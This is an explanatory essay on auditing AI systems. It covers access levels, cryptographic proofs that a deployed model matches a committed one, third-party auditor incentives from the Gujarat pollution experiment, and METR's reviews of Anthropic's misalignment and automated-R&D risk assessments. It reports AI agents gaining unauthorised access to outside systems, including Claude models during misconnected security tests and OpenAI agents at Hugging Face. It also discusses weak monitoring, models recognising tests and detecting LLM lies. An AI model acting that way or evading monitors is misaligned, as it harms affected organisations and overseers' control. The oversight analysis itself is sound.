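In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have access to a model's internals. This would let them attack the model more effectively to find its weaknesses, study how it works, and train it further to see what it can do. Godinot and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from their results on flexible models that regulators should either have more than black-box access or require certificates of fairness that are easy to verify.

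Companies resist giving access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend testing a system by its outputs. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, work for any kind of model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when an auditor needs more. The two sides agree that auditors need at least query access, and disagree mainly about how often it is enough.

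Cen and Alur also say that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This holds only if the builder gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model it could see. When the auditors estimated a small model's approval gap between two groups, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor's network was large enough. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

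Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect whether a builder had replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different query. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it made. When it could also see the model's raw scores and all its internal layers, it ranked a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one about 69% of the time on average. The auditor had no independent records of the right answers, which the check proposed by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues requires. An auditor with good data of its own may therefore still detect altered answers without access to a model's internals.

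Goyal and colleagues found that, in detecting lies by large language models, more data could partly make up for less access, and vice versa. An auditor that saw only the text and word probabilities of 3,000 replies ranked a lie above an honest reply 90% of the time. An auditor that saw a single internal layer did so 92% of the time with 100 replies and 98% with 3,000. But on new kinds of lies, the figure fell to 67% on average, even with all the data and full access. Extra data often made this worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned features of the lies they trained on. A regulator with full access could therefore still miss a kind of lie its auditor hadn't been trained to detect.

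Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over data and computing power as well as access. A regulator examining a lender's approval gap could reasonably accept many queries instead of a look inside the model. The terms of an investigation can matter as much as the level of access. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

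## Checking which model is deployed and who pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may be examining a different model from the one the lender uses for its customers. Cryptography can help with this. The regulator also relies on the auditor to report what it finds, and an auditor that the lender chose and pays has a reason not to. Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

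### Sealing the model

A lender can publish a *cryptographic commitment*, which ties it to one model without revealing the model. The commitment is a short string of characters computed from the model's parameters and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender can't find a second model that matches it. If the lender retrains the model, it has to publish a new string, so the regulator at least knows that the audited model is no longer in use.

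The fingerprint alone doesn't show which model turned down a particular applicant. For that, the lender needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The procedure has four steps:

1. The lender publishes the commitment before it serves any customers.
2. An applicant sends her details, and the lender returns a decision and a small file, the proof.
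3. The applicant, or a regulator acting for her, runs a public program on the commitment, her details, the decision and the proof.
4. If the committed model gives that decision for those details, the check succeeds. Otherwise it almost certainly fails.

A small file is enough because the program checks the calculation at random points. The lender encodes the model's arithmetic as polynomials. If it cheats, at least one polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. A program that picks one point at random from a trillion would miss the difference at most one time in a billion, and real systems choose from far more points. The lender also adds random numbers to the values it reveals, so that nobody can learn anything about the parameters from them.

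The lender could be required to prove any past decision on request, rather than every decision as it makes it. Suppose the regulator picks 200 past decisions at random. If the lender gave 2% of its customers a different decision from the committed model's, the regulator would catch it 98% of the time. At about a minute per proof, the check would take a few hours on one machine.

### Proving that a decision is fair

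*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses these methods to give each applicant a fairness certificate. The certificate is a number that measures how much her nonsensitive features could change without changing the decision, whatever the value of a sensitive feature such as sex.

Suppose a lender approves citizens who earn at least $40,000 and foreign workers who earn at least $44,000. A citizen who earns $50,000 gets a certificate of $6,000, the distance to the nearer cut-off. The lender would still approve her if she earned up to $6,000 less, whether she was a citizen or a foreign worker. A citizen who earns $42,000 should get a certificate of zero, because the lender would refuse a foreign worker with the same income.

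The main algorithm printed in the paper doesn't seem to guarantee that last result. It measures the distance to the nearest cut-off for each status and takes the smaller distance, which would give the second applicant $2,000. It includes no check that the decision is the same for both statuses. A verifier should also ask for a proof of the decision under each status, which would be easy to add to the algorithm.

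FairProof works only for very small neural networks. The networks it covers divide applicants into regions, and within each region the score is a linear function of the features. FairProof searches outwards from a given applicant, region by region, until it finds a point where the decision changes. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) avoid this search in *Certified but Private*. Their system, PANDA, calculates a range that contains the model's score for every small change to the inputs. If the whole range lies above the cut-off, no such change can reverse the decision. On the one FairProof network they could test, PANDA produced a proof in 35 seconds, about half the time FairProof took. It also handled networks more than 10,000 times larger, the largest of which recognised handwritten digits.

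The calculated range is often wider than it needs to be, so a builder can't prove every true claim. If the lowest score actually possible is 0.05 above the cut-off, but the calculated range extends to 0.02 below it, the proof fails even though the decision is safe. PANDA uses rounded numbers, so the proof covers a rounded version of the model. PANDA also reveals the number and size of the network's layers. Zhong and colleagues measured their times with simpler code that doesn't fully hide the model. They estimate that fully hiding the model would slow proofs by only a small constant factor.

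Other systems prove claims about a whole model instead of one decision. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proves an upper limit on how unfair a model is, and its method works for a network with 47 million parameters. The limit can be loose. If a lender proves that a gap is at most 20 points, the true gap could be 2 or 19. Confidential-PROFITT lets a builder prove that it followed a fairness rule while training a decision tree, so an overseer could enforce such a rule without seeing the model.

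### Proving an explanation

When lenders refuse a loan, they often have to tell the customer why, and they can manipulate the explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a lender prove that it calculated an explanation correctly from the committed model. The method uses LIME, a popular tool for explaining individual decisions. LIME generates a few hundred made-up applicants similar to the real one, scores them with the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores. The features with the largest weights are the explanation.

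Without a proof, a lender could base its explanations on a different model from the one that made its decisions. It could also keep inventing new sets of applicants until the explanation looked harmless. ExpProof prevents the second by having the lender commit to a random number in advance and the customer supply another. The sum of the two numbers determines the invented applicants, so neither side can control which ones are used.

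The lender also saves time by doing the hardest part of the calculation outside the proof. It finds the best formula in the usual way, then proves only that no other formula could be much better. PANDA also relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

A lender can still train a model to make biased decisions and produce innocent-looking explanations. The explanation would be a correct output of a deceptive model, and Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would take a proof about how the lender trained the model. LIME also describes the model only near one applicant, while the explainers that Blattner and colleagues propose describe it for the whole population. A regulator that wants a population-wide explanation could send the lender its own list of applicants, demand a proof of each score, and run the regression itself. ExpProof can prove 300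 scores from a small network, along with the rest of the explanation, in a little over a minute. At that speed, the 9,600 queries needed to measure an approval gap to within two percentage points would take about 40 minutes.

### Language models

People who use AI models over the internet may also question which model they are getting. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a service that passes requests on to AI companies could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, lets a provider commit to a language model and then prove that each response came from it.

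*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the overhead of proving a response is 70 to 95 times. ("MoE", or mixture of experts, is a design in which only part of the network works on each word.) That is too much for everyday use but might be acceptable for spot checks. If the overhead applies to computing costs, proving one response in 1,000 would add 7% to 10% to the bill. The provider must not be able to tell in advance which responses it will have to prove.

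| System | What the builder proves | Largest model tested | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | A fairness certificate for one applicant | 10 hidden neurons | 1.2 minutes on German credit data |
| ExpProof | A correct explanation of one decision | 2 layers of 16 neurons, or 6 decision trees | Up to 1.5 minutes with standard LIME |
| FairZK | A limit on a whole model's unfairness | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
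| PANDA | That small changes to the inputs can't reverse a decision | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 to 5.6 minutes |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. Checking takes about a tenth of a second for ExpProof and 10 to 14 seconds for PANDA's largest networks.

### What a proof leaves open

The usefulness of a proof depends on the claim it proves. A FairProof certificate, for example, measures what happens if someone's sensitive feature changes and the rest of her file stays roughly the same. US lenders may not use race as an input, so changing an applicant's race can't change the model's decision. A lender that marked down everyone from a mostly minority neighbourhood could therefore still get good certificates. The certificate can also be low for innocent reasons. If the income cut-off is $40,000 for everyone, an applicant who earns $41,000 gets a certificate of only $1,000.

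The choice of data matters just as much for claims about groups. Suppose a model approves 800 of every 1,000 men and 600 of every 1,000 women. If the lender chooses the test data, it can leave out 250 of the 400 women the model refused and give a valid proof that the model approves 80% of both groups in that data. The regulator should choose the cases itself, or both sides could choose them jointly, as they do with the random numbers in ExpProof.

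The lender could also give the correct model false information about an applicant. She can check her own income, but she may not know what the lender took from her credit file or how it calculated her debts. And a proof covers only the model's output, so it wouldn't reveal that a loan officer had overridden the model for certain customers.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Cryptographic proofs work for claims precise enough to compute. An overseer needs an auditor's judgement to find out whether the data are suitable or a safety process works, but the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors become more honest if someone else chooses and pays them.

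The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

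The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

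Towards the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. At those plants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often by a small margin, compared with about 6% under the new system. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system removed 50% to 70% of that error.

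Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

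Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the new system's four parts contributed, because every plant in the system got all four. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With a higher fee but no repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would do less good, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Other, non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right.

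### Applying this to AI audits

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge every lender or employer a fee and use the money to pay auditors. New York City's hiring law lets employers choose their own auditor, but it could require random assignment instead. Random assignment works best when there are many qualified auditors, as there were in Gujarat. Far fewer organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and if there were only two or three to draw from, it would be hard to exclude one with close ties to the company.

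Repeat measurements could work even better for a credit model than for a factory. Emissions vary from day to day, so a difference between two readings doesn't prove that the first auditor lied. A committed credit model gives the same score to the same applicant every time. If one auditor reports an approval gap of 3 points and another finds 9 on the same test cases, at least one of them has made a mistake or lied. The regulator would need to keep the test cases and, for a language model, hold constant the random numbers that affect its responses.

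An AI audit may affect the builder less than an audit in Gujarat affected a plant. A Gujarat plant that exceeded the legal limit could be closed, while New York's hiring law sets no limit to enforce.

The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to apply to the most capable models. It requires comparing the auditor's report with a later measurement, and nobody can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is low. An overseer could pay for accuracy on questions it can check, such as test scores, but auditors might then neglect the questions it can't.

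### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes assessments of the catastrophic risks from its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of *misalignment*, which here means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If a model is misaligned only in some situations, the company expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It also acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

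METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version, which includes material the company withheld from the public one. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The two sides therefore agreed on the rating but not on how long it would last. If the models are safe mostly because of what they can't do, the rating has to be justified again each time they improve.

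The withheld material made the reviewers more worried because it included examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues could warn the public about this without giving the examples. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details about gaps in its monitoring could help someone exploit those gaps.

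Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept all its conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but a veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften its criticism in advance. If a company does block a review, the public never sees it.

METR had better terms for a second review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the company's assessment. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed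 the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company hadn't adequately supported this claim.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with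 some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to step aside.

METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, though a reviewer without such ties might have been harsher. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Central payment wouldn't solve this, since METR would still depend on Anthropic for access. Only a law that guaranteed access and let someone other than the company choose the evaluator would give METR a position like that of the auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

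Even so, preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some relevant ones. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

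METR would have had little chance of noticing the gap if Anthropic had left those transcripts out. Commitments could help here too. If a company published a fingerprint of its logs every day, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had deleted or altered them, but couldn't detect activity the company never logged.
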